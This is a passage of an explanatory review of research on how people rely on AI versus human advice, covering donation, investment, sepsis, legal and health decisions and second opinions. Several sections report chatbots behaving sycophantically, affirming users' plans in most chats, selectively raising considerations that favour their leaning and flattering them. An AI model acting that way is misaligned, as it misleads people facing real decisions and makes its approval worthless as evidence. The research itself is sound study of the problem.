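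Maier and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference between the two advisors to their similar recommendations. When the chatbot suggested an amount to give, it was £36.70 on average, compared with £35.90 when a human did. Yet when the researchers put the decision directly to the same model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions were closer to what the person already had in mind. The human advisors came from the same pool of people as those they advised, so they presumably had similar views about giving to begin with.

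The AI and human advisors made similar recommendations, which explains why their advice had similar effects, but not why neither group differed from people who had no advice. A plausible reason is that the advisors rarely objected to anything, and an advisor who approves of a plan to give £20 usually won't try to change the amount. The chatbot approved of the person's intentions, explicitly or by building on them, in 87% of chats, and human advisors did so in 47%. The chatbot never openly challenged anyone, and human advisors did so in only 3% of chats.

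Approval was not necessarily a fault here, because there is no correct way to divide a lottery prize. But as in Musso's investment studies, people's opinion of an advisor was a poor guide to its influence. The study also found that people who thought their advisor had agreed with them more were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them, whether it was a chatbot or a human.

### How a person's own idea becomes an AI-endorsed plan

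*Sycophancy* is an advisor's tendency to affirm what a person already thinks or wants. When someone facing a major decision mentions the option they are leaning toward, a sycophantic chatbot can respond with reasons to choose it. The person then comes away with what seems to be independent support for their own idea, even though no one has examined it.

A chatbot can win agreement by selecting which considerations to raise, without lying or gushing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 62% of the considerations that an ordinary chatbot raised favoured the participant's initial leaning, and the share was above half in 28 of 30 decision tasks. The chatbot was more likely to raise a given consideration when it supported the participant's leaning. Two people who face the same choice but lean in opposite directions may therefore each get a list that tilts their own way but still looks balanced,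 such as one with six points in favour and four against.

Approval from a chatbot that approves most plans, good or bad, is weak evidence that a plan is sound. In an invented example, half of the plans people bring to a chatbot are sound, and it approves 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to only 53%. If it approved just 30% of the bad plans, the chance would rise to 75%. Users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell which of these two kinds of chatbot they have.

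Approval can make people surer of themselves, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or disapproving.

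People who received affirmation felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. The effects were smallest in the real disputes, which suggests that imagined ones exaggerate how easily advice changes people's minds about their own lives. Most of these measures are stated intentions. The measure closest to behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In it, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

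The experiments had no neutral advisor because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

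People preferred the advisor that affirmed them. They rated its replies as 9% to 15% better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view. One of the experiments with imagined disputes varied whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. They had a higher opinion of the supposed human, but affirmation influenced them equally in both cases.

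### Are chatbots more sycophantic than people?

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with humans and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. That figure appears to be the average gap in percentage points across three sets of messages. When people asked for general advice, humans affirmed their actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases and humans in none. On statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

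Humans score zero on the Reddit posts by design, because the researchers chose posts on which the verdict had gone against the writer. Any advisor, including another human, who sometimes disagreed with that verdict would look more sycophantic than the human baseline. Verdicts on the forum are also less clear-cut than a zero implies. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which uses posts from the same forum, describes them as typically lacking a clear consensus.

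Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to be argumentative. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. Neither is much like advice from a friend face to face. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, but report that the result held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

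The donation study offers a better comparison because its human advisors were ordinary participants having the same kind of live chat as the AI. These advisors affirmed people much more often than Reddit users did, but the share of chats with affirmation was still 40 percentage points higher with the chatbot. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion. Strangers in an experiment may be less supportive than friends, who have a relationship to protect, so the gap between a chatbot and a close friend could be smaller.

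The rate also varies between systems. Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the way people access a model matters too. A percentage from one study therefore may not apply to the chatbot someone is using today.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer answers that agree with them. The preferences Cheng and colleagues found fit this explanation. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of such ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the added validation often came where agreeing was appropriate. Ratings may push models toward agreement on some subjects without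 teaching them to flatter people in general.

### Disagreement that people choose

People don't always pick the advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisors answered each one. The first recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The third reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

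For example, someone who cares more about the people close to them than about achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The first advisor would tell them to go to the party because being there shows they care. The second would also tell them to go, but because it is good for their reputation. The third would tell them to stay home because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself.

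When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. The third advisor's lead is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people sometimes want advice to show them an alternative, and may welcome an alternative that starts from what they care about.

This is less at odds with the findings of Cheng and colleagues than it first seems. Their participants had already acted, and the disapproving advisor told them that they had behaved badly. Park's participants were still choosing between two respectable options, and the dissenting advisor accepted their values. People can more easily like an advisor who says "there is another way to care for your friend" than one who says "you owe her an apology". Park's participants also saw three answers side by side, so they could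 easily compare one that merely confirmed their leaning with the others, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one answer.

A central weakness of the study is that participants never said what they would do themselves. The researchers inferred it from the questionnaire, but someone who values security may still want to take the art residency, in which case the "opposite" advice would have matched what they wanted. Also, no advisor disagreed with both the person's values and the favoured option, so the experiment can't show whether people liked being challenged or liked that particular mix of agreement and disagreement.

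Participants no longer favoured the dissenting advisor when they chose which of the three, if any, to consult on new tasks, let draft a message or let act for them, such as by replying to an apology or screening job applicants. People may find a dissenting opinion attractive mainly when they can ignore it. The share of choices for no advisor rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting.

Someone who wants this kind of challenge from a chatbot can tell it what matters to them and ask for the best case for the option they are inclined to reject. Park and colleagues measured only which advisor people chose, so their study can't show whether reading such a case would change or improve a decision.

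## Advice on medical, financial, legal and personal decisions

A wrong guess about a stranger's weight has almost no consequences for the person guessing. Someone deciding about surgery or a lawsuit has more reason to check an AI's advice, but may also be more eager to let somebody else decide. Researchers can't put participants' health or savings at risk to find out which tendency is stronger, so most "high-stakes" experiments use imagined consequences or small payments.

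### Do higher stakes change reliance?

The ideal test would keep the task and the advice the same and vary only the stakes. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) kept the odds and the prize the same but varied the scenario. Each of 143 students at a German university played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would provide a service to customers. The students knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A card drawn from a pack of ten determined the result, and success paid €4.

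Although the algorithm was always the better bet, only 51% of students chose it over the experts when the service was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, compared with 71% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Choosing the experts cost a student only 40 cents on average, so students could avoid a choice that felt wrong without losing much money.

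The seriousness of the decisions may not have caused the difference, because reading a scan differs from choosing a recipe in many other ways. Students rated the recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below the criminal files at 8.7, and each service had only about 24 students. They were also choosing on behalf of customers, and may have thought that passengers would want a human driver. The experiment also measured delegation, in which the algorithm does the whole job, and people may be more willing to take an algorithm's advice than to hand over a decision. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the size of the harm from an algorithm's mistake did not affect people's aversion to algorithms.

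Roberts's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics comes closer to the ideal test. It used the judge-advisor method with 384 people and varied the stakes within a single investment task. Participants gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but this preference appeared only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. The weight they gave to AI advice did not change when the stakes were higher or when they were deciding for somebody else. A study of this size could have missed a small effect of stakes.

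Larkin, Drummond Otten and Árvai (2022), in *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*, compared two serious hypothetical decisions. Some participants imagined having a tumour that might spread, and chose between immediate surgery and waiting a year. Others imagined owning shares in oil and gas companies, and chose between moving into renewable energy now and waiting. Everyone made a first decision, rated their confidence in it, received a recommendation from a human expert or an AI, and decided again. The researchers combined each decision and its confidence rating into a point on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could calculate a weight of advice even though the choice had only two options.

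In the tumour scenario, people moved about 44% of the way toward a doctor's recommendation and 18% toward an AI's. In the investment scenario, they moved about 29% of the way toward a financial adviser's recommendation and 20% toward an AI's. The AI had about the same influence in both, and the gap was larger in medicine because people listened more to the doctor than to the financial adviser. Participants also rated their general trust in medical professionals at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for financial professionals.

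When studies compare fields, a strong preference for human over AI advice in medicine may reflect the standing of doctors rather than a special fear of machines where lives are at risk. The experiment by Larkin and colleagues can't isolate the effect of stakes, because a tumour and a share portfolio differ in more than seriousness. About a fifth of participants moved away from the advice, and the researchers scored them as ignoring it. The AI in the scenarios worked without direct human supervision, and the study was published before ChatGPT existed.

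Higher stakes may make people less willing to let an algorithm make a decision, but there is little evidence that they give its advice less weight when the stakes are higher.

### Doctors treating sepsis

The people in those experiments had no special knowledge. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical care physicians, most of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors read four to six patient descriptions based on real records. For each patient, they decided how much fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to use vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They received AI advice on all but one patient.

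The AI, which was not a chatbot, found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and compared how many had died under each of twelve treatment plans. When the researchers checked it against the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations did better overall than the original doctors' decisions. Its advantage fell sharply in some kinds of complex case and may have disappeared. The experiment used only complex cases, so doctors were getting the AI's advice where it performed worst.

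Each doctor saw the advice in one of three formats. "Recommended Treatment" gave the single plan with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" listed the two or three plans with the lowest risk, and "Options to Avoid" listed up to three with the highest. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every possible plan without seeing the AI's output. The table shows how often doctors chose a plan with the top rating for that patient, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

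| Advice | Chose a top-rated plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a list of options by an AI chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for doctors without advice. In the three cases where the listed options were good, 57.2% of doctors with the list and 29.7% of those without it chose one of them. In the three cases where the options were poor, the shares were 17.8% and 1.8%. The AI thus led some doctors to choose poor plans that almost none would have chosen alone, although most still chose something else.

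Warnings could mislead as well. When "Options to Avoid" included a good plan, the share of doctors choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many doctors in this group complained that they would rather hear what to do than what not to do.

The single recommendation did better than the two less directive formats, although the researchers had expected those formats to protect doctors' judgment by leaving them more to work out. Doctors who saw the single recommendation also moved toward the AI's plan, with agreement rising from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the shift was not reliably larger when the plan was good. But when the plan was poor, they often chose a neighbouring one, for example by accepting the AI's advice on fluids but changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the AI's.

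Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*, and think an unexpected recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the patient. One doctor wrote that the AI made them spend longer thinking because "I felt like someone else was watching over me". A simpler explanation for part of it may be that the AI could not propose conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. In one case, doctors who saw its recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than doctors without advice. They may have taken the direction of treatment from the AI and chosen a better option than any it could offer.

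The 56.3% is far above what the AI would have achieved alone, but the improvement over unaided doctors could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between "Recommended Treatment" and "Options to Avoid" is stronger. Both comparisons rest on the specialists' ratings, since no patient received any of these treatments, and the specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 ratings because they disagreed widely. The doctors received $75 regardless of how well they decided.

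### Patients and health advice

Recent evidence is more limited on how much patients rely on AI versus professionals. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI. The nature of the advice often mattered more than its source, and intuitive advice was easier to believe. People may therefore doubt good medical advice that is surprising, whatever its source. They may also find advice credible without acting on it, particularly when an AI has contradicted their own doctor.

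### Choosing an investment fund

A financial experiment can have a right answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion. In the Bayreuth experiment, described in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), two providers offered the same index fund with different fees. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the fund at the end. For almost any given payment into the fund, one provider was better whatever the market did, even though the fees looked like a trade-off.

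The reason is that both fees simply scale the final value. If someone pays in x each period, the purchase fee is b and the closing fee is a share a, then

final value = (x − b) × (1 − a) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so it doesn't affect which one is better. In an invented example, provider A charges 1 per purchase and 8% at the end, while provider B charges 4 per purchase and 2% at the end. For a payment of 100, A leaves 99 × 0.92, or about 91, and B leaves 96 × 0.98, or about 94, before growth, so B is better whether the market booms or crashes. For a payment of 40, A is slightly better, at 35.9 to 35.3, and the two are equal at 50.

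For participants who received advice, a random draw determined which provider the advisor would promote. The neutral chatbot and the chatbot presented as the bank's both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The human advisors were other participants who earned a commission if the investor took their recommendation.

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of participants choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was no less influential when participants knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. The human advisors were less effective than the chatbot in both directions, by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. In an exploratory comparison, working financial advisors came closer to the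 chatbot but did not match it.

If these effects are typical, the chatbot helps more people than it harms only when it recommends the better provider more than about 55% of the time, so one that chose at random would leave people slightly worse off than having no advisor. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would be right, because the researchers told this one what to promote. But it does show that people had trouble telling a good recommendation from a bad one, although they had all the information they needed. With the fees in the experiment, they could always have found the better provider by converting the purchase fee to a percentage of the payment, adding the closing fee, and choosing the lower total. In the invented example, the totals are 9% for A and 6% for B on a payment of 100.

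The chatbot's advantage over people is harder to explain. AI and human advisors exchanged about as many messages with investors, used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often, though the AI's replies were longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and its ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap. But GPT-5 mini had also been one of the advisors, so it may favour its own way of writing.

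### How good is the financial advice?

When nobody tells an AI what to promote, the quality of its advice depends on the question and the model. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models recommended portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Under the most cautious AI configuration, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference.

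The human advisers were biased too, as they tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. Choukhmane's research, described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, is more favourable to AI. It found that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend, although the AI was poor at some tasks, such as adjusting spending after a change in income. Clients may therefore be right or wrong to give a human adviser more weight than an AI, depending on the fee and on which model they would otherwise use.

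### Executives forecasting a share price

The human advisors in the Bayreuth experiment were paid to persuade, which is not the aim when colleagues talk a question over. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, compared that kind of discussion with consulting ChatGPT. They showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of chipmaker Nvidia's share price. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each participant privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half then discussed their forecasts with peers and half consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

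Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts of a share price became less accurate than before. Discussion with peers made people more cautious and improved their forecasts.

The finding about accuracy is less secure than the finding about optimism. The forecasts covered only Nvidia's share price over a short period, and if the price had risen more, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again.

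However, there is a plausible reason why ChatGPT would push forecasts up. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models shown past returns overestimate how much trends will continue. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. An AI that overestimates how much a steep rise will continue would encourage an error that a cautious colleague might correct. But the same technology recommended overly safe portfolios in the King's College comparison, so these findings don't show that AI makes investors bolder in general.

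### Legal advice with and without a label

In three experiments with 288 people in all, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues showed participants legal advice from lawyers and from language models without saying which was which. The questions came from traffic, planning and property law, according to TechRound, and participants rated how willing they would be to act on each answer.

When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. A second experiment with new participants found the same. When participants did know the source, the researchers explain in an article for Stuff, they were equally willing to act on either. Knowing the source therefore seems to have made participants less willing to follow the AI, or more willing to follow the lawyers, by about enough to cancel the advantage of the AI's text. So participants apparently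 did care whether a lawyer or a machine advised them, even though they were equally willing to act on either when the advice was labelled.

The researchers suggest that people may have preferred the AI's answers because the language was more complex. The lawyers used simpler language and more words. If complexity is the reason, the preference is a poor guide to which advice is legally sound, and explaining things plainly could make a lawyer less influential. In the third experiment, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the two sources apart. People who would want to discount legal advice from an AI may therefore be unable to do so when they receive it by email.

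The participants risked nothing by saying they would act on the advice, because they had no case of their own to lose. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* distinguishes between judging advice as a bystander and accepting it as the person who has to decide. Participants who rate answers to someone else's planning dispute are close to bystanders. A real client can also question a lawyer, and the lawyer can ask about facts the client left out. This exchange is much of what people pay a lawyer for, and a written answer to a fixed question doesn't allow it.

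### Health, careers and relationships in daily life

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, representative of the British population, talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the AI's advice.

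Of the participants who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The high figure for hobbies suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow or that people readily say they followed advice. The 16-point difference is therefore a better measure of what was special about personal advice, although it also depends on participants' own reports. The trial had no human advisor, so it can't show whether a friend or counsellor would have had more influence.

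The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had access to details about the participant, such as their age and answers to questions about the problem. These details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the chatbot had only a questionnaire to work with, and one that stores months of conversations has much more information about its user. Instructing the chatbot to give more actionable advice, or to follow more careful safety guidelines, did not reliably change whether people followed its advice.

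People followed health advice more often (73.0%) than career advice (64.8%). They were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but even for the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The researchers used an AI model to grade how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommended action was. These grades did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice.

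Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the risk. That is possible, but advice with serious consequences isn't necessarily bad advice. A person with worrying symptoms, for example, should follow a recommendation to see a doctor. To show that people relied too much, the researchers would need to know that the high-stakes advice was less reliable. The study's estimate was of less reliance at higher stakes, so a modest effect may exist. Most of the problems were not very serious, and the researchers did not assign participants to serious or trivial ones.

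The trial found little plainly harmful advice. A filter blocked potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and without it about 1% of participants would have received at least one. This is reassuring for short conversations with the general public, but it doesn't extend to people in crisis or to months of daily use.

The researchers found no lasting benefit specific to following advice about personal problems. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The initial gap may have arisen because talking about hobbies is pleasant, not because the advice did harm. Participants who followed advice felt better than those who didn't, and this was equally true for advice about problems and hobbies. This may be because people who are ready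 to change something in their lives are more likely to follow advice and would feel better anyway.

Well-being after three weeks is also a limited test of advice on a career or a marriage, since good advice to leave a job could easily make those weeks worse. *When AI Gives Advice* assessed the advice itself. Across two studies, 210 experts compared answers from language models with top-voted answers on Reddit, and they ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This supports giving AI advice considerable weight compared with advice from strangers online, although a friend who knows the people involved could still do better.

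People don't accept whatever a chatbot tells them about their lives, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were much easier to mislead about physics and logic. Perhaps people judge reasons better when the reasons appeal to their values than when they depend on unfamiliar facts. Flattery may also make a chatbot's advice more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people more often followed advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them, although overall sycophancy made no detectable difference.

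### Comparing the four fields

Only the sepsis and fund experiments included both good and bad advice and a standard for telling them apart. In both, people moved toward the bad advice. Poor advice led some doctors toward poor plans, but no format made their decisions detectably worse than those of unaided doctors. Bad advice from a chatbot, however, made the investors' choices worse by almost 30 percentage points. The doctors had years of training and could amend a plan, while the investors had to choose one of two funds. The sepsis AI also gave only a brief recommendation, whereas the chatbot could provide arguments for its recommendation. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

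People do not always prefer human advice when a decision is serious. They listened to an imagined doctor far more than to an AI, but were as willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice as on a lawyer's. A chatbot promoting a fund influenced people more than a person paid to promote it did. The human's standing in the field and how well each advisor argues seem to matter at least as much as the stakes.

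The fields also differ in how much time people have to correct a mistake. A sepsis plan covers four hours, and a doctor can change it when the patient's blood pressure changes. A saver who picks the more expensive fund may lose money for thirty years without noticing. In a legal dispute, it may be too late to get another opinion once a person has signed an agreement.

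## Whether people seek a human second opinion, and how advisors respond

A human advisor can stop a bad plan that an AI has endorsed only if the person with the plan asks for a second opinion and the advisor takes the request seriously. Most polling on whether people ask is about health, where several surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover what people do besides consulting a chatbot. The evidence on how advisors respond comes from experiments.

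### Seeing a doctor as well as a chatbot

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health the figure was 42%, though only 234 people had used AI for this and the margin of error is 8 points. Young people followed up less. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had done so without following up, which is nearly six in ten of those users.

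Many people who see a doctor after using a chatbot were going to do so anyway, so the visit isn't evidence that the chatbot prompted it. In a late 2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 59% of recent users said they used AI for their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they used it afterwards. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 22% of US adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, while 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. For people asking about a diagnosis, the doctor gave the first opinion and the chatbot may be giving the second.

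Two of the surveys provide more direct evidence that AI sometimes replaces a human opinion, because they asked people whether it had. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice. In King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 21% of the 866 respondents who had used AI for health advice said they had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response.

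Gallup projects from its 14% figure that about 14 million adults skipped a visit, which looks too high. A quarter of US adults, or about 67 million people, have used AI for health information at some point, and 14% of 67 million is about 9 million.

In the British survey, 76% of those who had used AI for health advice said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice. The survey didn't establish how many of them went, or how many would have gone anyway, so it can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce doctor visits overall. To find out, researchers would have to give a random half of a group access to a chatbot and compare the number of appointments in each half.

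Skipping a visit isn't always a mistake, since some complaints are too minor to need a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. These are self-reports, though, and a patient who wrongly skipped a test might say the same until the illness got worse.

People often don't check health information from other sources either. In a separate KFF poll, only 36% of people who got health information from social media said they checked with a doctor afterwards most or all of the time. That question was about a habit, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% for AI. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 online workers about several sources. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed it. Both rates were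 lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The number of chatbot users is small, and a cross-check could mean looking at another website rather than asking a person.

### Why people stop at the chatbot

KFF asked people why they had used AI, not why they hadn't seen a doctor afterwards, so its results only suggest why some didn't follow up. Most users (65%) gave wanting quick information or support as a major reason. Another 19% said they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, these shares were 29% and 38%, which may partly explain why young people followed up less.

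In Britain, where National Health Service (NHS) GP appointments are free, waiting matters more than fees. A quarter of the people King's College London surveyed said they had used AI because they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 39% because they weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a GP. People may also hesitate to take time off work. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment.

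People may also stop at the AI's answer because they are satisfied with it. In the KFF poll, 92% of people who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of its responses, but only 19% were very satisfied. Only 18% of AI health users cited information as reliable as a provider's as a major reason, although 65% cited it as at least a minor one. Few people seem to skip the doctor because they have great faith in the chatbot. For someone who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment, the realistic alternative to AI advice may be no advice, and recommending a second opinion doesn't change that.

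### Legal disputes and investments

The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot for help with it. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, and the charity concludes that people were using chatbots to supplement other help.

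That conclusion holds if the 6% is a share of the chatbot users. If it is a share of everyone with a dispute, it comes to about 86 people, more than a third of those who used a chatbot. The other help also may not have come from a lawyer. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that AI users were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity. A chatbot may have referred them there, or people with harder disputes may try more sources of help. Some clients instead used a chatbot to check their lawyer's work, as Dela Torre did.

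The best recent survey on investment decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. It covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, according to Panayi in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media*. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. The survey measured opinions, so this doesn't show how many had done so or would otherwise have paid an adviser. But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and people who believe that have less reason to pay someone to check a chatbot's answer.

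### Whether approval discourages people from asking

People who have heard an AI approve their plan may feel less need to ask anyone else. A good test would have an AI approve a plan for some people and question the same plan for others, then record who sought another opinion. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering chatbots give some reason to expect an effect. Affirmation made people more certain that they were in the right and more eager to return to the same chatbot, although people who return to a chatbot can still ask a friend.

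Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, measured whether people would pay for a second opinion, but all the advisors were human. Participants estimated how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, though they could see only nine of them. They earned a $5 voucher if their answer was within 10 of the correct number, 301. Their first advisor knew the correct number but earned more if they guessed too high, and participants were told this. In the second of the four experiments, 87 participants received $2 that they could keep or spend on the opinion of another advisor, who had seen the whole grid and was paid only if the participant answered correctly.

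Although everyone knew about the first advisor's conflict of interest, 29% kept the $2 instead of buying a second opinion. People who trusted the first advice more were less likely to buy one. This fits the idea that approval discourages people from seeking a second opinion. But people rated their trust at the end, so hearing an honest second opinion may have lowered buyers' trust in the first advice.

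People who had received more exaggerated advice had more need of a second opinion, but they were not detectably more likely to buy one because they couldn't tell good first advice from bad. If the same is true of AI advice, people can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong to decide when to ask for a second opinion. Deciding in advance to get one on any plan above a certain cost would avoid this problem.

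Price and advisor quality strongly affected whether people bought a second opinion. In the third experiment, 79% of people bought a fully informed advisor's opinion at 50 cents, and 48% did at $3. When the second advisor had seen the grid for ten seconds, 53% bought at 50 cents and 18% at $3. Even good advice was a poor deal at $3, because the price used up the gain from being right more often. A lawyer's fee is usually much smaller than the loss from a bad house purchase, so we can learn little from these prices about whether a second opinion is worth buying for a major decision.

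### How advisors react to clients who use AI

Human advisors may think less of a client who also consults an AI. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira tested this in four experiments, published as *Offended by the Algorithm* in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each had roughly 180 to 300 participants, according to *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026). Participants read that they had advised a client who then also consulted either another human advisor or an AI. In all four experiments, they were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted an AI than with one who had consulted another human. They also tended to rate the client who had consulted an AI as less competent and less warm.

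In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined being a travel agent who had spent an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through either another human agent or an AI agent, and came back a few months later for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client who had booked with the AI. The participant's character lost the booking in both cases, so lost income doesn't explain the difference.

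Spassova and Palmeira suggest that advisors react this way because they think AI is far inferior to them and feel insulted when a client puts the two in the same category. Participants' reports of feeling offended statistically accounted for the effect. The reaction persisted when the client had used AI only for background information or to complement the human's advice.

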